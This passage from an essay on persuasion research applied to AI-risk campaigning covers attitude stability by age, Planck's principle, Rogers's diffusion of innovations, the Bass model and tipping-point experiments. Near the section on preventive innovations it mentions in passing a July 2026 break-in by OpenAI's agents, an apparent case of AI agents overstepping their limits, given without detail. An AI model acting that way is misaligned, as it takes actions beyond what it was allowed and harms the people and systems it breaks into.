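- first and third: *r*₁₃ = *q* × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

*q* = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ ÷ *r*₁₃

Suppose that in two groups the correlation between consecutive interviews is 0.60, so a researcher with only two interviews would see no difference between them. In one group, the first and third interviews also correlate at 0.60. Reliability is then 0.60 and stability is 1, which means the answers are noisy but nobody's views have changed. In the other group, the first and third interviews correlate at only 0.45. Reliability is then 0.80 and stability is 0.75, which means people have changed their minds.

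Krosnick and Alwin used a statistical model that corrects for unreliable answers, and young adults in these surveys were still the least stable. The oldest voters had also seemed changeable, but this was because their answers were less reliable.

The correction removes noise, but it doesn't account for differences in what people live through. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this by studying an event that reached everyone, the Watergate scandal that forced President Nixon to resign in 1974. Its results support the impressionable years hypothesis, so more eventful lives don't fully explain why young adults' views drift more.

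Tyler and Schuller (1991) tried to measure experience directly by asking people about their experiences as well as their attitudes. Younger adults reported more of some kinds of experience that might change their minds. But older people's later attitudes were the most strongly linked to how good or bad their experiences had been, which Tyler and Schuller took as a sign that older people were more open to changing their minds. Visser and Krosnick object that attitudes can also shape experiences. Someone who expects bad treatment may provoke it, or remember an encounter as worse than it was. If older people do this more, they would seem more open than they are.

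### Older people who changed with the times

Generations have shifted their views late in life. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) used 25 American surveys from 1972 to 2004, with 46,510 respondents, to track how the views of each birth cohort changed as it aged. According to *Aging Liberally* (2008), a University of Vermont article about the research, views changed more among people aged 60 and over than among those aged 18 to 39. The older group mostly became more tolerant on subjects such as the roles of women and African Americans and the civil liberties of atheists and gay people.

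The Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes exceptions on premarital sex and divorce, about which both age groups became more conservative. It also points out that older people began with far more conservative views, so they had further to move. Because each survey questioned new people, the researchers could measure only the net change in each group. If some young adults became more liberal while others became more conservative, these changes would cancel out and young adults' views would look stable.

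The results are strong evidence that old people can change their views on social questions, but they don't show that the old are easier to persuade than the young.

### Giving everyone the same message

Experiments that give people of different ages the same message are a better test of persuadability. In each of three telephone studies, Visser and Krosnick found more change among the youngest and oldest adults than among the middle-aged.

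In 1996, interviewers told 1,511 Americans about an imaginary war and asked whether the United States should intervene. They then asked whether people would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would. According to the study's equation, 62-year-olds were about 15 percentage points less likely than 18-year-olds to say they would change their minds. The share rose by only about five points between the ages of 62 and 89.

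A 1986 survey of 1,113 people in the San Francisco Bay Area tried to change people's answers with objections instead of an authority. Interviewers asked about four policies on racial equality and immediately challenged each answer. For instance, they asked supporters of preferential college admission for Black students whether they would still support it if it meant fewer places for qualified white students. 73% of people changed their answer on at least one policy. Some may have changed only to please the interviewer, so interviewers also asked how important it was to them that other people accept them. People who cared more about acceptance changed more, but this didn't account for the differences by age.

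The third study is the most relevant to AI risk, although it was the smallest. In the winter of 1995–96, when global warming was a much less familiar subject than it is now, interviewers asked 505 people in Ohio whether it would be good, bad or neither. A random half answered straight away. The others first answered questions about how warming might affect things like sea levels, rainfall and wildlife, and whether those changes would be good or bad. Thinking about the consequences made people about 16 points more likely to call global warming bad. The effect was smallest among people aged around 50 and larger among the youngest and oldest.

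In the Ohio study, nobody argued for a position, so participants had little to agree with out of politeness. The study also had a comparison group. Careless answers would be equally common in both halves of each age group, so they couldn't create a false effect. But 505 people are far too few to measure precisely how an effect varies with age.

Visser and Krosnick also used one-tailed tests throughout, which make it easier for a predicted result to count as significant. Even so, the rise in openness in old age was only marginally significant in the study about war. Pooling all three studies makes the curve more convincing, but it is still shallow. Openness probably falls between 20 and 50, but the rise in old age is less certain.

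### Why middle-aged people might resist

Visser and Krosnick looked for the cause in other surveys about long-running political issues. People cared most about these issues at around 45 to 50 and began to care less after about 65. How much they thought they knew, and how certain they were, also rose and then fell with age. If people resist persuasion because they care and know about an issue, middle-aged people may not be especially resistant to a message about AI, since few of them feel well informed about it.

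Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, propose a different cause, social power. People expect those in charge to be firm, and those in charge come to expect it of themselves. In a survey of 912 American workers, power over others at work peaked at about age 50. Middle-aged people were also the most likely to say it is better to have definite opinions than to stay neutral.

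To test whether power explains resistance, Eaton and colleagues had 1,449 people who supported the death penalty, or were neutral about it, rate it before and after reading a message against it. The curve had the same shape as before. People of about 49 changed their ratings least, but only about a quarter of a point less than 18-year-olds did on a seven-point scale.

The curve appeared only among men, and among employed men, having power explained part of it. Women also held more power in middle age, but neither their age nor their power at work predicted how much they changed.

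The test also had no control group, which matters because the researchers had excluded everyone who opposed the death penalty at the start. Some of the remaining people had presumably chosen a favourable answer more or less by accident, and would tend to choose a less favourable one the second time even if they had read nothing. If the youngest and oldest people gave the least reliable answers, this shift alone could produce the curve.

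Power is therefore a plausible explanation with fairly weak support. If it is right, a campaign faces a trade-off, because the people best able to act on a warning are also the least likely to accept it. It would also mean that a young manager is harder to persuade than an older colleague with no staff.

### How rarely adults change for good

None of these experiments followed people for long enough to learn whether the changes lasted. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied persistence without any message, using Americans who answered the same questions three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For each of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, they estimated:

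third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. φ is the important number. If people have a settled view and only stray from it temporarily, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better, and φ rises towards 1. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

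One question was whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all these changes had been temporary or accidental, about half of the 257 would have kept their new answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey put the number of lasting changes at 18. The number is probably nearer 37. If 37 people had really changed, half of the other 220 would also have kept their new answer by chance, and those 110 plus the 37 make 147. That is still only 1.6% of the sample.

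About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. Among the 108 that did, age made a consistent difference to only 22. Lasting change was more common among younger people on 14 of these and among older people on eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Changes in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative fitted the impressionable years hypothesis very well, with no sign of lasting change after the age of 30.

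Later researchers have mostly argued about how to interpret such results. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same surveys as 536 separate sets of answers. Settled views better explained 71% of the sets, lasting change better explained 16%, and the rest were unclear. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six much longer-running surveys from five countries and found that adults do change lastingly, but only a little compared with how much people differ from each other. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that researchers have disagreed because they asked whether people change instead of how much.

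These surveys give us reason to expect that much of the change seen just after a message will disappear, at any age. They don't prove that a good campaign would fail, because they measure what happens in ordinary life.

The exceptions are encouraging for people trying to change minds about AI. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when political leaders were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Lasting change was also common when the subject of a question had itself changed. For example, confidence in the executive branch shifted durably after a new president took office. AI systems change much faster than governments do, and a person who dismissed the danger in 2022 was judging very different technology from today's.

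Kiley and Vaisey's method would also miss a shift that moved everyone equally in the same direction. The 2023 rise in concern about AI seems to have been such a shift.

### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents change their minds. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". If Planck was right, campaigners should give up on older AI researchers who reject warnings and concentrate on graduate students.

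Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested the claim in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by studying 67 British scientists who were adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Within ten years, most had accepted that species evolve. Those who held out were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the idea. The older scientists who accepted it did so about as quickly as the younger ones.

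Evolution had unusually strong evidence and a famous advocate, so other ideas may have depended more on older opponents dying. The scientists also only had to accept that evolution happens, and many still doubted Darwin's explanation of how it happens. Even so, a campaigner in 1860 who ignored every naturalist over 50 would have missed many future supporters.

The death of a leading scientist can still change a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. Many of the new papers came from outsiders to the field, and they were unusually likely to become highly cited.

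This is good evidence that prominent scientists discourage newcomers, perhaps without meaning to. We can learn little from it about whether old scientists can change their minds, because the study counted papers and didn't measure opinions. The outsiders also didn't have to be young.

AI has at least one counterexample to Planck's claim in Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. He was 75 when he left Google in 2023 and began to warn publicly that AI could threaten humanity. One man's change of mind can't establish a rule, but waiting for sceptical researchers to retire would be slow and might not work.

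### Young and old audiences for a new issue

Nobody has shown whether AI risk messages change young people's views more than older people's. Research on other subjects gives a modest reason to expect more change among people under about 30, and possibly among the very old.

That advantage may be smaller for AI than for older issues. A retired teacher and a student have both had about four years to form a view of chatbots, so a new message doesn't have to outweigh decades of experience for either of them. But the teacher has settled views about government, big business and earlier technology scares, and might judge AI by those. The Ohio study also hints that middle-aged people can be harder to persuade even on a fairly unfamiliar subject.

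The case for students depends more on how long a change lasts. A view adopted at 20 could last for sixty years, as it did for some of the women at Bennington, but a person who is easy to persuade of a view may be just as easy to persuade out of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message moves students by 6 points and middle-aged people by 4, and that each year students lose 15% of the remaining effect and middle-aged people lose 5%. After four years, the effect is 3.1 points for students and 3.3 for middle-aged people. More of the effect on students would last if their views hardened as they approached 30, but by then they would also have heard many other messages.

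A change in someone's views or habits seems to last longer when the people around them share it. The Bennington women lived among liberals for years, during college and afterwards. Kiley and Vaisey similarly found more lasting change in habits that involve other people, such as going to church, than in private opinions. A campaign that wants lifelong supporters would therefore probably gain more of them from a weekly student group than from a single lecture to a much bigger audience.

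Higher turnout among older people offsets some of their resistance to persuasion. In the 2020 presidential election, the Census Bureau found that 51% of American citizens aged 18 to 24 voted, compared with 76% of those aged 65 to 74. At those turnout rates, a message that persuades 60 of every 1,000 young people but only 40 of every 1,000 older ones wins about 31 voters among the young and 30 among the old.

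Other kinds of influence take even longer to arrive. If power at work peaks at about 50, a student who is 22 in 2026 will reach that peak in about 2054. Political influence comes later still, since the median member of the House of Representatives was about 58 at the start of 2025 and the median senator about 65. But many engineers at AI companies and many of the staff who advise members of Congress are in their twenties and thirties, so a few well-placed students could have influence over AI within five years.

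A campaign that wants Congress to pass a law before 2030 therefore has no good reason to put students ahead of retired people, who are more likely to vote and may be no harder to persuade. Students are a better audience for an organisation that is recruiting future researchers and officials, or that expects the argument about AI to last for decades.

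## How early adopters make a new view acceptable

An audience's value depends partly on how much it influences others. The best-known account of how that influence works comes from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist. He spent decades collecting studies of how new ideas and practices spread, a process he called diffusion. His evidence comes mainly from farming, health and consumer goods, so nearly all of it has to be extrapolated to AI.

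Even good ideas can spread slowly. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, tells of an English sea captain, James Lancaster, who in 1601 gave lemon juice every day to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, but by the middle of the voyage scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other ships. A naval doctor, James Lind, confirmed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but the British navy didn't adopt it until 1795. Rogers thinks the navy was slow partly because rival remedies had their own champions, and partly because Lind was not prominent in naval medicine. A correct warning about AI could also be ignored because of who gives it.

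### The stages of a decision

Rogers divides a person's decision about something new into five stages:

1. Knowledge: the person learns that it exists and roughly how it works.
2. Persuasion: they form a favourable or unfavourable attitude to it.
3. Decision: they choose to adopt or reject it.
4. Implementation: they put it to use.
5. Confirmation: they look for support for their choice, and may reverse it.

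Someone might hear about AI risk on a podcast, come to agree, decide to support a law, write to a lawmaker, and then drop the subject when friends laugh at it.

According to Rogers, mass media work best at the knowledge stage, when people first learn of a new idea. When people are deciding whether to adopt it, they rely more on others like themselves, who can tell them what it would mean for someone in their situation. A campaign that gets on television may therefore make an argument widely known without making it respectable.

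People don't always go through the stages in this order. Rogers (1983), in an earlier edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, recalls a meeting in a Korean village where an official lectured on contraceptive coils and then asked for a show of hands. Eighteen women volunteered and went straight to a clinic. Group pressure led them to decide before they had much chance to form their own attitude.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

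In the classic study of diffusion, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross asked why some farmers took up hybrid corn ten years or more before others. The seed left the experimental stage in about 1927, and almost every farmer in Iowa was using it a little over a decade later.

Rogers reports that all but two of the 259 farmers in the two communities adopted the seed between 1928 and 1941. Only 10% had adopted it by 1933, but 40% had by 1936. Adoption then slowed as fewer farmers were left to adopt it, so a graph of the total over time looks like a stretched S.

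The typical farmer first heard of the seed from a salesman, but farmers most often said their neighbours had persuaded them. They were also cautious, on average taking about nine years to adopt the seed after hearing of it, and growing a small amount for three or four years before planting all their corn land with it.

Rogers faults the study because Ryan and Gross never asked farmers which other farmers they had learned from. The S-shaped curve can't supply this information, because it can appear even when nobody influences anyone. If most farmers were about equally ready to buy the seed, with a few much readier and a few much less so, a steady fall in its price would produce the same curve.

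### Innovators and early adopters

Rogers sorts people into five categories by when they adopt something, measured in standard deviations from the average date.

| Category | Share | When they adopt | Rogers's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations early | Venturesome |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | One to two standard deviations early | Respectable |
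| Early majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation early | Deliberate |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation late | Skeptical |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one standard deviation late | Traditional |

Rogers set the share of people in each category by choosing where to divide a bell curve, so the 2.5% figure for innovators is not a finding about how many people are venturesome. He acknowledges that there are no sharp breaks between the categories.

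Rogers had good reason to divide the first sixth of people to adopt an idea into innovators and early adopters, though people often call the whole group early adopters. Innovators can cope with uncertainty and failure, and many of their friends live far away. Their neighbours often see them as odd and take little notice of what they do. Early adopters are only slightly ahead of everyone else. Others respect their judgement and check with them before trying something new, and early adopters keep that respect by choosing carefully. When they take up an idea, more cautious people can see that someone sensible has done so.

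A failed health campaign in Peru shows what can happen without early adopters. A health worker called Nelida spent two years urging the women of Los Molinos, a village of 200 families, to boil their drinking water. By local custom, only sick people drank boiled water. Of two women Rogers says Nelida concentrated on, one was known to neighbours as "the sickly one". The other was shunned as an outsider from the highlands and had no standing to lose by ignoring custom. Nelida persuaded 11 families. Rogers thinks she should have worked with women whom others looked up to. If anything, the two women's example may have reinforced the belief that boiled water was not for healthy villagers.

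The people who warned of extinction from AI in the 2000s, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were innovators in this sense. Many researchers thought them eccentric. Geoffrey Hinton and the other scientists who spoke up in 2023 were more like early adopters. Their warnings probably made the subject more respectable, but ChatGPT had come out only months earlier, so nobody can say how much of that year's rise in public concern the warnings caused.

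Respected people are also harder to recruit than enthusiasts. Rogers notes that they tend to follow the norms of their group, so where a group is hostile to an idea, its leaders usually are too. If campaigners use a local leader as a spokesperson too often, the leader begins to look like a professional campaigner, and people stop listening.

Half of Americans are already concerned about AI, so general concern may no longer depend on early adopters. But choosing a candidate because of AI is still unusual, so making AI a political priority may depend a lot on whether the first people to do so are respected by others.

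### Age, education and status

Rogers concluded that age doesn't reliably predict who adopts new things early, contrary to the common belief that young people go first. He counted 228 studies that had compared the ages of earlier and later adopters. About half found no difference, 19% found that earlier adopters were younger, and 33% found that they were older. Counting studies this way ignores how large or how good they were, but his conclusion is reasonable.

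The corn study alone would have suggested that early adopters are younger. *Mass Media, New Technology, and the Public*, a textbook chapter, reports that younger and better-educated farmers tended to adopt the seed first. Rogers reanalysed the data and found wider age differences when he used farmers' ages at adoption instead of at interview. A farmer interviewed at 45, for example, might have adopted the seed at 35.

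Education and social status are better predictors of early adoption. About two-thirds of the studies that looked at status found that earlier adopters ranked higher. They can more easily recover from a mistake, and some innovations are expensive.

The anthropologist Frank Cancian proposed an exception, but it fitted only 23 of 49 sets of data, which is no better than chance. He argued that while an innovation is still uncertain, people slightly above the middle of their community hold back more than people slightly below it, because they have more to lose. If he were right, a campaign would find it harder to recruit respectable people early.

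### Early users of AI and early worriers

The people who use AI early and the people who worry about it early are overlapping but different groups. Seismic's Tech-Positive Urbanites belong to both, but a campaign that recruits enthusiasts for new technology can't assume that they will also be quick to worry.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports surveys of more than 10,000 Americans conducted between April and August 2025. Only 6% used AI every day in their personal lives, and they had highly positive opinions of it. Among Americans in general, 44% thought AI was a bad thing and 35% thought it was a good thing.

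Comparing age groups gives a different impression. Chatbot use fell steeply with age, while distrust of AI's safety hardly changed.

| Age | Have used a chatbot | Do not trust AI to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 68% | 67% |
| 35–49 | 64% | 65% |
| 50–64 | 48% | 63% |
| 65 and over | 28% | 64% |

Both results can be true, because daily users were too few to affect the average much in any age group. The heaviest users seem to have been less worried than other people, at least in 2025. This doesn't show that using AI reassures anyone, since people who distrust it have less reason to use it. A person can also like today's chatbots and still fear what more capable systems will do.

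Daily users are probably a more ordinary group now. In Pew's 2026 figures, about a third of adults under 50 used chatbots every day, so they may not share the enthusiasm of Civiqs' small group.

Enthusiasts might still be worth addressing, since Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs moved optimists most. A warning from someone who clearly likes AI may also be harder to dismiss as fear of anything new, though no one seems to have tested that.

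### The Bass model

The marketing researcher Frank Bass turned the idea that buyers influence other buyers into an equation:

rate of adoption = (p + qF)(1 − F)

In any year, each person who hasn't adopted something has a chance of roughly p + qF of doing so, where F is the share of people who already have. The term p is influence from outside, such as news and advertising, and it stays the same however many people have adopted. The term qF is the influence of people who have already adopted, so it grows as their share rises.

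In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass applied the model to past sales of eleven kinds of long-lasting household goods, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (1990), Sultan, Farley and Lehmann combined 213 later uses of such models and found average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year.

With these values, 3% of people a year adopt at the very start, when F is 0. Once half have adopted, the rate is (0.03 + 0.19) × 0.5, or 11% of everyone a year. After that it falls, because there are fewer people left to persuade. The peak comes at:

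ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(12.67) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

If outside publicity doubles, p becomes 0.06 and the peak comes two years sooner, after about 4.2 years. The table compares this with doubling the influence of adopters.

| Share who have adopted after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average values | 4% | 9% | 33% | 81% |
| Publicity doubled | 7% | 16% | 52% | 92% |
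| Adopters' influence doubled | 4% | 13% | 66% | 99% |

Publicity makes the most difference at first, when there are few adopters to talk to. By the fifth year, doubling how persuasive adopters are has more effect than doubling publicity. With the average values, only about 21% of people ever adopt because of outside influence, and other adopters persuade the rest. Doubling publicity raises the 21% to 31%.

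The model is less useful for forecasting. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* shows that a common method of estimating p and q gives biased values that change as later data come in, so the first few years of data predict later adoption poorly. The model also assumes that everyone in the target group eventually adopts, as *The Bass Model*, a marketing text, states explicitly.

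Concern about AI hasn't followed such a curve. In Pew's surveys, it jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since. With the average values, a view held by about half of people should have been gaining about 11 points a year. The jump seems to have come from outside influence, such as news about ChatGPT, and there is little sign that worried people have been converting others since. Another possibility is that concern on this question will never rise much above half, because people can also answer that they are equally concerned and excited.

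### Opinion leaders and the people who follow them

The idea that a few people pass influence on to everyone else predates Rogers's book. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. They found that people were more likely to discuss politics with those around them than to follow it in the media, and that these conversations did more to sway votes. They proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, people whose views others tend to follow, and then to everyone else. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz supported this in 1955 with interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois.

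Later researchers objected that most people hear news directly from the media, not through a leader. The corn study suggests that both views are partly right, since farmers heard the news from salesmen but were persuaded by their neighbours. All these studies are limited because they relied on people to know and remember who had influenced them.

Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds raised a more serious challenge in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007). They simulated networks in which some people influenced many more others than average. Each simulated person took up a view once enough of the people who influenced them had done so. Watts and Dodds started the view with one person and counted how many others eventually took it up.

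A view usually spread further when it started with someone in the most influential tenth than when it started with an average person, but the advantage was often modest. Whether it spread widely depended mostly on whether the network contained enough easily influenced people. Watts has compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends much more on how dry the forest is than on the spark.

Followers matter so much because they can persuade others in turn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a religious leader persuades 20 people, and each person persuaded then persuades 0.5 others on average. The total is 20 + 10 + 5 + ..., or 40 people. A leader who persuaded twice as many people directly would bring in 80. But if people were easier to persuade, so that each convinced 0.8 others on average, a leader who persuaded only 20 directly would bring in 100.

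In Watts and Dodds's simulations, influential people had more contacts, but each contact was no more likely to trust them. Rogers's early adopters matter because people trust their judgement, so the simulations don't prove that opinion leaders are unimportant, and Watts and Dodds didn't claim that they do. The lesson for a campaign is to look at a leader's followers as well as the leader. A famous scientist whose audience has already made up its mind may add less than a little-known teacher whose colleagues have never thought about AI risk.

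### How far worry spreads like a product

A farmer who planted hybrid corn could expect a better harvest that year, and his neighbours could see it from the road. Starting to worry about AI brings no such visible benefit. It resembles what Rogers calls a preventive innovation, which people adopt to avoid a harm that may never happen, such as a seat belt or insurance. Even when a preventive innovation works, the only result is that nothing bad happens. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002), he explains that these innovations spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed.

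People may approve of a preventive innovation and still not use it. In surveys Rogers cites from countries such as India and Pakistan, at least 80% of parents knew about contraception and favoured it, but only 15% to 20% used it. Some couldn't easily get contraceptives, and others feared side effects. Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap between offering to sign a petition on AI and signing one.

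AI risk is an even harder case than seat belts, because a seat belt protects the person who wears it, while one voter's support for an AI law makes almost no difference to that voter's own safety.

Rogers suggests that an event, which he calls a cue to action, can sometimes turn a favourable attitude into behaviour. Many women start using contraception after a pregnancy scare, for example. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might have been such a cue for AI, but even afterwards hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's polls. Few Americans had any direct experience of the break-in, whereas a pregnancy scare happens to the person who then has to act.

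The 2010 chapter *The diffusion of innovations perspective* reports that prevention campaigns based on diffusion theory have tended to do better than others. This is encouraging, but campaigns planned around a theory may also be better run in other ways.

Unlike a campaign to change habits, a campaign for a law can succeed without everyone adopting anything. It needs enough support for lawmakers to act and for the law to survive. Seat belts show that both conditions matter. In 1974 an American law required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it so much that Congress reversed the law within about a year, Rogers writes. In the late 1980s, many states passed laws that required people to wear seat belts.

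Unlike most products, opinions also have opponents. Bass's equation has no term for people who spread the opposite view, or who adopt a view and then drop it. The effect of counterarguments in AI Impacts' informal poll suggests that opponents can matter a great deal.

Rogers warned that his own field suffered from pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, and quickly. He thought this was partly because the organisations that paid for the research were often promoting the innovation, and partly because successes are easier to study than failures. Campaigners who look for lessons in successful movements can also be misled, since failed movements may have used the same methods.

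Fast adoption doesn't show that an idea is sound. The number of CAT scanners in American hospitals and clinics rose from 45 in 1974 to 1,471 in 1980, and a congressional office concluded that they had spread without detailed proof that they were safe and effective. Worries can also exceed the evidence, as young Americans' beliefs about job losses to AI seem to in Talev's poll.

The word "laggard" reflects the bias. Rogers kept the term but admitted it was unfair, because people with little money can be right to wait until they are sure something works. People who reject a warning about AI may also have reasons. Many of the objectors Rethink Priorities surveyed had heard the warning and ranked it below other dangers, so there is little reason to expect them to change their minds just because others do.

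## Tipping points and the choice of whom to reach first

Some people will support a cause when nobody around them does, and others wait until most of their friends have joined. A person's threshold is the share of others who must hold a view or act before that person does. Small differences in thresholds can determine whether a view reaches everyone or stops with the first person who holds it, so they affect whom a campaign should approach first. The research below comes from farming, health, climate education and games played for money, and none of the experiments is about AI.

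### Two nearly identical crowds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person will riot alone. Another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to someone who will join only after the other 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and the riot grows until it includes all 100.

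If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a lone rioter, so the riot would end there. Granovetter points out that newspapers would report a radical mob in the first case and a single troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Inferring what people want from what they do is therefore risky. If no engineer at an AI company speaks publicly about the dangers, perhaps hardly any of them are worried, or perhaps many would speak if two or three colleagues went first.

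Granovetter writes the process as an equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, only about four people ever act. If it is 13, everyone does, because the wider curve includes a few more people with low thresholds, and their acting prompts others to act. No opinion poll could measure thresholds precisely enough to tell these two groups apart, so a campaign can't expect to know in advance where a tipping point is, or whether there is one.

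Persuading any one bystander to join would restart the stalled riot. Even the person with a threshold of 99 would do, because the two people with a threshold of 2 would then see two rioters. Persuading the person who broke the window would be wasted effort, because that person is already rioting.

### Views that need more than one source

News travels quickly through acquaintances, because they know people our close friends don't. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that this doesn't hold for everything that spreads. A football score or a cold is a simple contagion, meaning one person is enough to pass it on. Joining a protest or adopting an unproven technology is often a complex contagion, meaning people need to see at least two others do it first.

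Hearing from the same person twice doesn't count as hearing from two people. If a step seems risky or odd, one enthusiastic friend may never be enough to persuade someone to take it, however often they bring it up. A cold, by contrast, can spread through repeated contact with one person. If each meeting carries a 10% risk of infection, ten meetings carry a risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. Some actions, such as strikes, pay off only when many people join in. A surprising claim is easier to believe when it comes from several people. Others may shun someone who acts almost alone. Excitement also builds when people gather. At least the second and third reasons could apply to a warning that AI might cause human extinction, which many people would find hard to believe and embarrassing to repeat.

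The difference affects where to begin. Imagine 100 people in a circle, each of whom talks only to the two nearest people on each side. Two of them start with a new view, and in each round everyone who holds it tells the people they talk to.

| | The first two people are neighbours | The first two people are on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| One source is enough | Everyone agrees after 25 rounds | Everyone agrees after 13 rounds |
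| Two sources are needed | Everyone agrees after 49 rounds | Nobody else ever agrees |

News spreads almost twice as fast around the circle when the first two people to hear it are scattered. But when people need to hear a message from two sources, it doesn't spread at all from scattered starters, because nobody in the circle talks to both of them. For the same reason, a single friendship between two towns can spread news but isn't enough to spread a movement, which Centola and Macy say needs a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the same two groups.

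This result depends on the assumption that people never act on less confirmation than they need. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that if people occasionally do, connections between distant groups speed up the spread of complex contagions too. Real people are surely that inconsistent, so clustering won't always be the better choice. Still, a campaign with five places at a workshop on AI risk has some reason to offer them to five colleagues from one office instead of one person from each of five offices. The five colleagues can back each other up when they return to work.

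### A committed minority of 25%

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small group can overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, the researchers paired group members at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face, which each then named. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who used a new name every time.

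In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of members, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other participants adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed to establish the new name made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

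A quarter can be enough because nobody in the game sees the whole group. In the researchers' model, people choose the name that would have worked best in their last dozen or so meetings. If 25% of a group uses the new name, the chance that most of someone's last 12 partners used it is about 1.4%. If 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%. Anyone who meets such a run of partners switches to the new name, which makes similar runs more likely for everyone else.

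Centola and colleagues stress that the tipping point is not always 25%. Estimates from earlier theories and case studies ranged from 10% to 40%, and in the team's model the tipping point rises when people have longer memories.

### Groups that stay stuck

Nobody in the naming game had a reason to prefer either name. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members would be better off changing. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. Within each group, students were repeatedly paired at random, and each chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, and every group settled on it. The rewards then shifted, one person at a time, until everyone would earn more from green. But people whose choices didn't match their partner's paid a penalty, which was largest for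 those who switched when few others had.

The tipping point in this game is:

0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of choosing the preferred colour ÷ maximum penalty)

If the benefit is 14% of the maximum penalty, 43% of the group must switch before the rest have a reason to follow. If it is 40% of the maximum penalty, the tipping point falls to 30% of the group. The researchers ran nine versions of the game, with six groups playing each version.

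| Version | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the first to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
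| A poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

Groups that could have lowered the penalty for switching raised it over time instead. Faster news discouraged those who switched early, probably because they quickly saw that almost nobody had joined them. These early switchers tended to be more comfortable with risk and less fond of conforming, and most of them earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue.

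The poll's effect is the most interesting result for a campaign. Participants already knew how quickly preferences were shifting, so they could have worked out that most of the group wanted green. The poll probably helped because everyone saw the same signal at the same time and knew that the others had seen it too. With only six groups per version, though, its advantage over the weaker remedies could be due to chance.

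### From paid games to opinions about AI

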